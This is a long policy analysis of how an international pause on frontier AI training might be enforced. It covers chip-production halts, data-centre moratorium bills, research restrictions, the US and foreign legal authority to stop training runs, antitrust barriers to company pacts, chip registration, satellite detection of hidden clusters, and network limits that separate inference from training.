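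In the early months, though, the choice between a limit of 16 and one of 64 would matter little, because inspectors could not reliably find clusters of either size. Scher and colleagues expect that finding sites with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their draft gives states 120 days to register and consolidate everything above the limit. They also mention a staggered version in which states declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following thirty days. This would suit what inspectors can do at first but give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

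### Making companies serve customers instead

Under the AI Futures Project's first option for the United States, the government could require frontier companies to use all their compute to run inference for outside customers. Any chips the customers did not need would stand idle. Auditors would only have to check that the chips were serving customers, rather than count the FLOP used in each training run, and the companies would keep their revenue.

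The group names two main weaknesses. Companies could use the time to generate data for later training, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient. A company might also arrange for a friendly customer to do forbidden work, such as having the model produce and grade training examples and then selling them back to the company. The group would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of customer use. In the simplest version, even safety research that needs compute would stop, because auditors would struggle to distinguish it from work on capabilities.

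The requirement fits frontier companies well because they have customers and the government knows who they are. It fits a military laboratory or a university less well, so a broader pause would still need a limit on training runs.

The option would be much more disruptive between rival states. The AI Futures Project doubts that two governments could quickly set up an inference requirement that both would trust. Without preparation, it says, each might have to temporarily shut down the large majority of its chips. The first order could then interrupt the services a pause is supposed to preserve. Equipment that keeps existing chips from training would avoid this, which is another reason to develop it before the pause.

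The other options would follow once the government was ready to let training resume. In one, companies would devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. They would have to publish the safety research, so a company that slipped capability work into it would be giving the results to competitors. The safety share might start at 5% while auditors learned to supervise it. The other option would let companies use an AI model in their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

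The last option limits the risk itself. In the group's example, each company is allowed a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe. This figure comes from a calculation in which regulation cuts the overall chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. The group calls the limit enormously high by aviation standards, but thinks companies might find even that extremely difficult to meet. Assessors would need time to develop a trustworthy way to estimate this risk, so a risk limit could not be ordered first.

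### Halting chip production

The central order in the hardwired pause is to stop making training-capable chips. It goes to TSMC, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory and designers such as Nvidia. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a similar halt as a separate plan, the Chip Production Moratorium. They cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. They think an early enough moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even if governments left existing chips alone.

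That hope was more plausible in 2025 than it is now. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian writes that OpenAI trained Astra at a single site larger than Central Park. Halting chip production would leave that site and its chips intact, and a company could use them to train a successor in about five months. *AI Breakout Time*, the forum post that borrows from the Iran deal, also concedes that existing chips would need separate controls.

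Barnett and colleagues say that states could easily verify a production halt for themselves, for example from satellite images and electricity use. They rate the technology for confirming that a plant has shut down as ready, but say that inspections of a working plant, to check that it makes only permitted designs, need significant further effort. This difference matters because some of the same production processes also make smartphone chips, and few governments would close a plant that supplies the world's phones. Notes to the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* say that AI chips are easy to recognise by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits, but inspectors would still need to be inside the plant to check.

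The order should cover sales as well as production, since chips already in a warehouse could otherwise reach a secret buyer. Under the MIRI draft, member states could normally sell chips to each other, with tracking, but not to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China. MIRI's team favors the stricter rule for equipment because chips last only a few years, while a new factory could supply a country for many years after it left the agreement.

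*AI Breakout Time* suggests a simpler target, the lithography company ASML. Governments can trace a purchase of $400 million much more easily than one of $40,000. But a first order aimed at ASML would take effect slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have.

The MIRI draft would let a plant make AI chips as long as inspectors could track them to a declared site, because new chips would be valuable for running existing models. Production would stop wherever inspectors could not track the chips, and the team would consider a complete ban only if tracking failed. On the first day, however, no plant would have the necessary tracking in place. Read literally, the draft would therefore halt all production and let plants restart as inspectors approved them, which would initially have nearly the same effect as the hardwired pause. Later, the MIRI draft would let approved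 plants resume making training-capable chips, while the hardwired pause would limit them to inference-only chips.

### Freezing new data centres

Members of the US Congress have already written a bill for only one of the five orders, a freeze on data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March 2026, and the House version followed on 24 June, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a statement from her office. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would forbid owners to build or upgrade AI data centres from the day it became law, and would halt projects already under construction.

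The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Twenty megawatts would power about 14,000 H100 chips if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. A breach at this scale would be easy to notice because a builder can hardly hide the construction site or its power supply. The Energy Department could also inspect sites, issue subpoenas and refuse future permits.

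The bill contains no restrictions on training, although *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents it as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI." A company could use every chip it already has to train a stronger model, and the freeze might encourage this if companies put scarce computing power toward whatever use promised the greatest advantage. The bill would limit the size of later training runs by preventing companies from assembling larger clusters, but the same shortage would also limit inference for customers.

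The ban on upgrades could also obstruct the later stages of a pause. The bill does not define "upgrading". If the term includes replacing old chips, owners could not replace training-capable chips with inference-only ones. A freeze meant as part of a longer pause would need an exception for such replacements.

The conditions for ending the freeze go far beyond AI training. Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement, share the industry's wealth with the public, and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, among other things. These laws would have to state expressly that they end the freeze. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. A country that had stopped all frontier training but had no laws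 protecting workers from displacement would apparently still be subject to the ban.

Free Beacon objects that the bill is unilateral disarmament, because other countries would overtake American companies while the United States was already under cyberattack. The export ban would partly address this objection by denying American hardware to countries that kept building, but it would not stop China from using its own chips. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

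### Restricting research

Research restrictions are the most controversial of the early orders, and Scher and colleagues say that such bans are normally a bad idea. They include one because better methods would gradually make any fixed limit on training ineffective. If the FLOP needed for a given capability continued to fall threefold each year, in less than six years a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. Progress might slow once nobody could test new methods at full scale, but it can also come in jumps. According to an estimate the team cites, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required computation by a factor of about seven.

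The draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on ways to spread training across many small sites. It also restricts work on better chip manufacturing and on faster or more efficient AI chips. A technical division would classify each activity as banned or as controlled, which means it could continue under supervision. States could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

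The team estimates that this order would apply to thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people. Governments could quickly stop the obvious cases, such as work on new training methods inside frontier companies, but would need longer to decide exactly which research to prohibit. Barnett and colleagues say that defining and prohibiting dangerous research needs significant effort, while they consider FLOP limits technically ready.

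Breaches would be discovered mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also compare the code used in supervised training with a list of approved techniques, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that inspectors could review the training data, since better data also makes models more capable. None of these checks would reveal a good idea that a researcher kept private until the pause ended.

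The restriction on chip design conflicts with the hardwired pause, which requires engineers to develop efficient inference-only chips. If governments issued the MIRI list unchanged on the first day, they could delay the replacement chips that the last stage depends on. The technical division could solve this by classifying work on those chips as controlled, but it would have to do so early.

### Training ban or production halt first?

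The case for banning training first is that the United States and China could quickly order their own companies to stop, without waiting for Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. A delay would also give companies time to train more large models. In one month, 100,000 H100s can perform about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI limit, and a pause that began after such a run would leave the resulting model in use.

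The case for halting chip production first is that each delivery adds more chips to supervise. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts in which computing power increases tenfold in two years, or about 10% a month. At that rate, the total would rise by almost half during the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for registering chips. *The Closing Window* also rates new chips as easier to track than those already sold, so governments could begin where they have most control. It is also easier to see from outside that a factory is idle than that a data centre has switched from training to inference. Governments that trust each other very little might therefore find a production halt easier to agree on than a training ban.

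But waiting to halt chip production is less dangerous than it looks from the growth figure alone. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. New chips that inspectors track from the factory to a declared site add work but relatively little danger. A production halt also wouldn't stop a training run due to finish next month. For a short pause, the training ban is clearly the more urgent order. For a ten-year pause, governments would need both, and they could issue both on the same day if the chipmaking countries have joined.

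If those countries have not joined, Washington and Beijing could still stop training, require their own companies to declare every new delivery, and hold new chips in guarded storage until inspectors were ready. Factories would keep running, though this would be expensive if the chips sat unused for long. Governments could release the stored chips within days if the pause ended early, and they would already know where the chips were if it lasted.

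## What would bind companies before the treaty is enforced?

A treaty creates duties between states, so a company has to stop a training run only when its own country's law requires it. That law may come years after leaders agree to a pause. If the American and Chinese presidents announced a halt to all training above an agreed limit while an American developer was halfway through a five-month run, several things would have to happen before the US government could legally force the developer to stop.

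| Step | What has changed | Must the developer stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Two leaders have stated an intention | No |
| Signature | Each state must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose | No |
| Ratification | Each state has agreed to the treaty, which may still need other members before it takes effect | No |
| Entry into force | The states owe each other a halt | Usually not under American law |
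| National legislation | A statute forbids the run | Yes, once its terms are precise enough to apply |
| An agency with powers | Officials can define a "run", demand records and enter the site | Yes, and they can find out whether it has |
| A penalty | Courts can punish a breach | Yes, and disobedience becomes expensive |

The treaty's entry into force would probably not be enough to bind US companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that many treaties do not operate as domestic law until Congress passes a statute to implement them, and that the president cannot give them that effect by order. A training ban would almost certainly need such a statute because it would create new offences.

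This route can be very slow. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the Senate approved it in April 1997, days before it took effect. Congress passed the implementing act in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its rules for chemical companies in December 1999. In that time, a developer could complete sixteen five-month training runs, one after another. Governments alarmed enough to agree on a pause would presumably move faster, but they would still need some way to bind companies in the meantime.

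### What states can promise before ratification

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main code of treaty law, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but accepts much of it as customary law.

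Lawyers could disagree about whether one training run would breach this duty under Article 18. Carrying on as before does not normally defeat a treaty's purpose. But a run that produced the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent would be hard to undo, which makes the case for a breach stronger than for a late report. No court has applied Article 18 to anything like this. In any case, the duty falls on the state, so the developer could ignore it until its government acted.

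Article 25 goes further by letting states agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. Each state can normally withdraw by giving notice that it will not join. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators still ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and Dutch courts eventually upheld the awards. For a compute pause, states could provisionally apply the training limit and the duty to declare large sites, and leave the harder provisions for later. But provisional application does not give a government new powers at home, so it works only where national law already lets officials give the necessary orders.

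The president can also make an executive agreement, which does not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty does. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld one, the deal that freed American hostages in Iran. But the justices relied on emergency powers that Congress had already granted and on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements. An executive agreement on AI would raise the same question as a provisionally applied treaty: which statute lets the president stop a training run?

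Finally, the two governments could issue parallel national orders before agreeing on a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests this way in late 1958. The suspension lasted without a treaty until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in the meantime. Parallel orders are probably the fastest way to start a pause, but either government can cancel its own order overnight.

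### Could the president stop a training run today?

The US government plausibly has enough influence over a few companies to halt frontier development with essentially no preparation, as the AI Futures Project claims, but its legal authority to do so is doubtful. No federal statute expressly allows the president to forbid an American company to train a model on its own chips in the United States, and existing powers each cover only part of the problem.

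**Export controls** are the strongest constraint. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can restrict shipments of chips, chipmaking equipment and model weights, and Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from ordinary court review. A domestic training run is not an export, but American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in California as an export to that person's country. The department could therefore obstruct a run indirectly by requiring licences for foreign researchers, although an all-American team could continue.

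The US government has already used export controls for leverage. Earlier in 2026, it imposed them on a leading frontier AI company with little justification, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on "super intelligence", said the government would probably do so again if a company did not "cooperate". Such pressure might well make a developer stop a training run, but China would have little reason to trust a halt that depended on an unwritten threat.

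**Emergency economic powers** come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president must declare a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and can then block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. These powers are suited to banning the rental of American chips to a foreign developer. To apply them to a domestic training run, government lawyers would have to argue that foreign investors, customers or suppliers give the run a sufficient foreign connection. Nobody has tested that argument for AI training. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that the justices would read it narrowly.

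**The Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes how administrations of both parties turned the law into a general economic tool by widening the definition of national defence. The Biden administration extended it to AI by requiring developers to report safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). But requiring reports is much less intrusive than forbidding AI training, and the Act is meant to get things produced.

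The president might try to get round this by allocating computing power to essential inference, leaving little for training. But to control a civilian market under the Act, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. The fine for a wilful breach would also not deter a company, because it is at most $10,000, about a third of the price of one H100. The alternative penalty of a year in prison might deter an executive.

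The administration's newer AI policies cover the release of models, not their training. A June 2026 order created a voluntary review of up to 30 days but gave no authority to approve or block launches, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By October the administration had a framework whose text it had not published. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system. A company could comply with a release rule while training ever stronger models for its own use.

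A lasting ban therefore needs Congress. The statute would have to define which training runs are prohibited, name an agency, give its inspectors access and set penalties large enough to deter companies. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that would do part of this by letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm". That test might not cover a half-trained model whose abilities nobody has measured.

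### Lawsuits and compensation

A developer ordered to stop training without clear statutory authority would probably sue within days. Its best precedent is *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Judges have also become less willing to find sweeping powers in old statutes with general wording. But they often defer to the president on national security, and a recent AI disaster would make them more reluctant to suspend an order. If a judge did suspend it, even for a few weeks, the training run could continue while China was supposedly complying with the agreement.

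The developer might also argue that training is protected speech. Scholars at the Cato Institute say that developing and using AI involves many kinds of expression that the First Amendment protects. That argument is stronger against an order aimed at a model's political opinions than against a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which applies whatever the model is meant to express. No court has decided how the First Amendment applies to a training ban.

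Developers might also seek compensation for a training ban, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In the closest precedent, the government ordered gold mines to close during the Second World War so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court held that they were owed nothing, since the government had not taken possession of the mines. A developer that can still use its chips for inference keeps more than the mine owners did, so a claim over a training ban looks weak.

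The position changes if the government later makes owners surrender their chips. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court required the government to pay for raisins that growers had to hand over under a federal programme. An order to destroy chips or disable them permanently would fall somewhere between the two cases, and the compensation, including replacement hardware, would be enormous. Foreign owners might also bring claims under investment treaties. Congress could avoid years of litigation by setting a compensation formula in the same statute as the ban.

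### Who could give the order elsewhere?

In **China**, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and the State Council, the cabinet, can issue binding regulations. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which supervises online services, would be a natural enforcer. Its 2023 rules on generative AI would not be enough, because they exempt organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public. But the authorities often direct large companies informally, and a developer would be unlikely to fight such an instruction in court, so Beijing could probably stop a commercial training run faster than Washington could. American officials would have a harder time confirming what Beijing had ordered, especially at military sites, which answer to the Central Military Commission.

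Under the **European Union's** AI Act, a model is already presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can change this threshold by delegated act, without full approval from the Parliament. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But these powers apply to models on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so lowering the threshold would put more models under scrutiny without stopping any training.

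A European training ban would need a new regulation, which the Parliament and the member states normally take years to agree on. Article 122 of the EU's founding treaty offers a faster route. It lets the member states' governments adopt emergency economic measures on a proposal from the Commission, without a vote in Parliament. They used it to cut gas consumption in 2022. It is untested as a legal basis for a training ban, and national governments would still be responsible for military projects.

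The **Netherlands** matters because ASML is based there. Under European and Dutch export rules, the government can refuse export licences for the company's most advanced machines, and it could start doing so quickly. Halting production would probably need new legislation. In September 2025 the economy minister used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to control decisions at the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, then suspended the order in November. But that Act exists to keep essential goods available, so, like its American counterpart, it is an awkward basis for an order to stop making something.

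### Why companies can't simply agree among themselves

If governments are slow, the few frontier companies could agree among themselves to pause, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, including bare agreements to limit output, and judge others by weighing their benefits and harms to competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that a pact to slow AI development could count as a limit on output, and that a safety motive would be unlikely to save it if a court applied the automatic rule. The firm thinks companies would face much less legal risk if they shared safety research and each set its own development schedule.

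The main uncertainty is whether safety can count as an antitrust defence at all. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended an agreement not to compete on price by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) believes this case may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Others in the same survey think the ordinary balancing test can handle genuine safety cooperation. Both views could be right, because sharing information about a dangerous flaw is very different from agreeing to delay a product.

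Four subscribers to AI services have already sued, alleging that the companies agreed to a slowdown on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other companies' leaders endorsed it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own. They still have to show an agreement, and public support for an idea is weak evidence of one. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule. A signed pact with dates and compute limits would be far easier to challenge in court, and private plaintiffs who win can recover triple damages.

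EU law is no more lenient, since it specifically prohibits agreements that limit technical development. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, recalls that the EU fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required, even though they had not fixed any prices. An AI pause would serve a better purpose, but the case shows that European regulators can treat a pact on technology as a cartel.

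Companies would have several kinds of protection, which vary a lot in strength:

- **A government order.** If the government tells each company to stop, the companies need no agreement with each other. This is the cleanest solution.
- **A statutory exemption.** Congress could protect a defined pause from public and private lawsuits. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked for a broad exemption of this kind.
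- **A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act.** Section 708 gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when the government sponsors and approves their cooperation. Washington used it for medical supplies in 2020. Its use for a slowdown is untested, but it may be more helpful to a pause than the Act's power to issue orders.
- **Agency guidance.** The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter reassures them about that department but does not stop a subscriber from suing.
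- **An independent auditor.** In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers pause whenever one of their models failed a test for dangerous capabilities. They suggested that a shared auditor could pass on the warning, which might ease some antitrust concerns because rivals would exchange less information directly. If the developers had promised each other to pause, however, the agreement would still exist.

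Officials seem unlikely to grant the exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He suspects they want to protect themselves from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any frontier company with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy that allows companies to share information about cyber threats. That policy helps with technical warnings, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop their models.

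### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a useful test of how much a voluntary agreement can achieve. The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. They also agreed to meet to set standards.

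The accord doesn't limit training, so a company could start a larger training run without breaking any of its promises. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign, though both companies own some of the world's largest data centres.

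A voluntary promise can have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deception, and it might treat a company's false claim to have an outside auditor the same way. Investors could also sue over misleading statements. Nobody has tried to enforce the accord in either way. Trump's signature did not exempt the companies from antitrust law, so they face the usual antitrust risks if they begin to discuss how quickly to release or train models at their meetings on standards.

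The accord would be more useful as preparation for a pause. Auditors who already monitor training could later confirm that a run had stopped, if a new agreement gave them that task and a government had the right to see their findings. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That wording allows for legislation but does not commit any signatory to support it.

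### States that stay outside

A treaty does not bind a state that has not accepted it. If the United States and China stopped training, a developer could look for a country with enough electricity and chips that was outside the agreement. The two governments could forbid their own companies and citizens from training models there and refuse to supply hardware. They would have much less control over a foreign company that already had its chips.

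Besides sanctions and a ban on chip sales, Scher and colleagues propose visa bans on such states and the disruption of dangerous projects "if needed". The trade measures have a good precedent in the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined, giving them a reason to join. Disruption is legally riskier. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with Security Council approval, and a training run that might produce a dangerous model years later is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

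The Security Council could also close much of the gap without ratification by each state. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can impose duties on every UN member when it finds a threat to peace. It used this power in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution on AI training would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. States would still have to pass their own laws before any company had to obey, and many were slow to pass the laws that Resolution 1540 required.

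## How would existing chips be kept from training in the meantime?

A developer that obeyed an order to stop training would still own its training-capable chips and could restart within hours. Governments would therefore need to know where these chips are and what they are computing throughout the interim period, probably for several years.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues describes the steps in the most detail. Its rules apply to every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents. Smaller sets are exempt as long as their owners do not pool them or connect them into a larger cluster.

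### Declaring the chips

The draft's 120 days for registering and gathering these clusters run from the treaty's entry into force. The list must give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Three further duties keep the list accurate:

- The state updates it at least every 90 days.
- The state gives 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. The technical body must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it.
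- Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, because somebody might repair them.

An appendix to the same draft gives a different timetable.

| Deadline | Clusters that authorities should be monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 |
| Day 100 | More than 100 |
| Year 2 | More than 16 |

The appendix allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips, but the treaty text requires states to register them within 120 days. The longer deadline is more realistic because small clusters are hard to find. If the treaty kept the 120-day deadline, many honest states would be in breach by the fifth month, and it would be harder to tell them apart from dishonest ones.

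The small clusters matter less at the start because most chips are in a few very large sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that authorities would register most chips quickly, though registering most clusters would take much longer. The "Day 1" deadline also assumes that domestic authorities would already be tracking clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, and would have trained staff and prepared secure sites to receive chips.

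### Checking the declarations

Domestic authorities would check the declarations against the sales records of chip suppliers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and of server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They could also use tax filings, because a company that spends billions of dollars on chips will normally deduct the cost from its taxable income. Customs records would cover most of the remaining chips, since those made in Taiwan and used elsewhere have to cross at least one border. If a chip appeared in these records but in no declaration, its owner would have to show whether it was resold, scrapped or left out of the declaration.

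Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of the sales data instead of every invoice, interview some of the people who build and maintain data centres, and visit any site with unexplained electricity use. Members could also demand a "challenge inspection" of a place that another state has not declared. The researchers argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a supplier whose records investigators can trace.

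Public information already identifies the owners of most frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU*, a review published in July 2026, cites a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million such chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the review, investigators could probably trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Governments would probably trace more than Epoch because they can demand tax and customs records. But knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them, and Epoch, which searched only for large sites, has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total.

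Smuggled chips are a particular problem because official sales records trace them only as far as the last honest buyer. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Chinese owners who declared these chips would reveal that they had obtained them despite American export controls, so negotiators would probably have to offer an amnesty. Governments could also buy the chips from their owners.

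A census that finds nearly all the chips could still miss a dangerous number. If it found 98.5% of the 20.2 million, as the AI Futures Project expects, about 300,000 would be missing. That is three times as many as OpenAI reportedly used to train Astra. The missing chips would be much less dangerous spread across thousands of small offices than in one large data centre, so investigators would have to search for hidden sites as well as missing chips.

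### How small a cluster can inspectors find?

*How to Catch a GPU* divides the enforcement of a pause into three tasks: supervising known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. It compares eight proposals and concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first as dangerous training became possible on smaller clusters. Supervision and tracking are more robust because inspectors already know about the chips involved.

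The review estimates that data centres can be reliably detected if they hold at least roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents and the owner is not trying to hide them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment visible in satellite images. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in such images. It recognised every site in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

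A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment similar to that of many ordinary commercial buildings, and at 100 the cooling equipment does not help identify the site. Electricity records are also less helpful for smaller sites. According to an estimate the review cites, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts, as do many other businesses.

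According to the review, a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if the owner is hiding the site, although one at the upper end would probably be difficult to conceal. These figures are rough. The 10,000 limit depends on Clymer's analysis alone, as the review acknowledges, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public research describes.

Inspectors can reliably find clusters of 10,000 chips or more, but the MIRI rules apply from 16 chips. Between those sizes, enforcement would depend mostly on honest declarations, sales records and whistleblowers. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would exceed MIRI's training limit in three days but need four years to match an Astra-sized run, which would give investigators many chances to find it. The search would therefore protect fairly well against a secret frontier model but poorly against smaller breaches.

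That protection would weaken as training methods improved. After two more years of progress at the recent threefold annual rate, the four-year run would take only about five months. Controls on new chips would strengthen the protection. If no new chips could reach hidden sites, the secret stock could not grow and would gradually wear out.

### Gathering chips into registered sites

Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would stay where they are, under the same owners. They would receive monitoring equipment and extra security to prevent anyone from removing chips. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move their chips into larger supervised sites and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do with rented computers. Governments could encourage the move with payments or cheap electricity.

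The technical body could demand further moves if a state had more sites than inspectors could cover. The draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. It also calls for owners to keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible, which makes the chips easier to supervise and lets inspectors shut them down without cutting off unrelated services.

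Finding the large sites might take days or weeks, but moving the smaller clusters could take longer because the receiving sites may need more space, power and cooling. If governments had already frozen data-centre construction, they would need to exempt these upgrades.

Concentrating chips in known places also makes them easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage because it deters cheating. A government that distrusts its rivals might see the register as a list of targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk in the 1991 START I treaty, when they exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified annex. But those weapons included mobile missiles and submarines, which were harder to destroy than a data centre because they could move.

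### Telling inference from training

Inspectors cannot determine from a chip count whether the chips are being used for training or inference. A single chip does much the same arithmetic in both, so the differences most useful for telling them apart are in how chips work together.

Training requires chips across the whole cluster to exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can run inference almost independently of other groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

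Suppose a model has a trillion weights, and the groups of chips training it have to exchange a two-byte correction to each weight. Each full exchange is two terabytes, which would take 2.3 days over a link that carries 10 megabytes a second. A training run with 10,000 exchanges would take more than 60 years. The same link could easily carry the model's answers to users, since 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, is only 0.4 megabytes a second. Inspectors could impose the limit with modified network equipment and watch that equipment with cameras, without reading any of the company's code.

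But slow links between groups would not stop training inside a group. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 H100s would need about 300 years for an Astra-sized run but only 23 days to perform 10^23 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for further training of an existing model. The method is therefore good at blocking new frontier models, but inspectors would need another way to catch smaller forbidden runs. *Mechanisms* also warns that advances in training over slow connections could defeat the limits, and that strict limits might allow text services but not image or video services.

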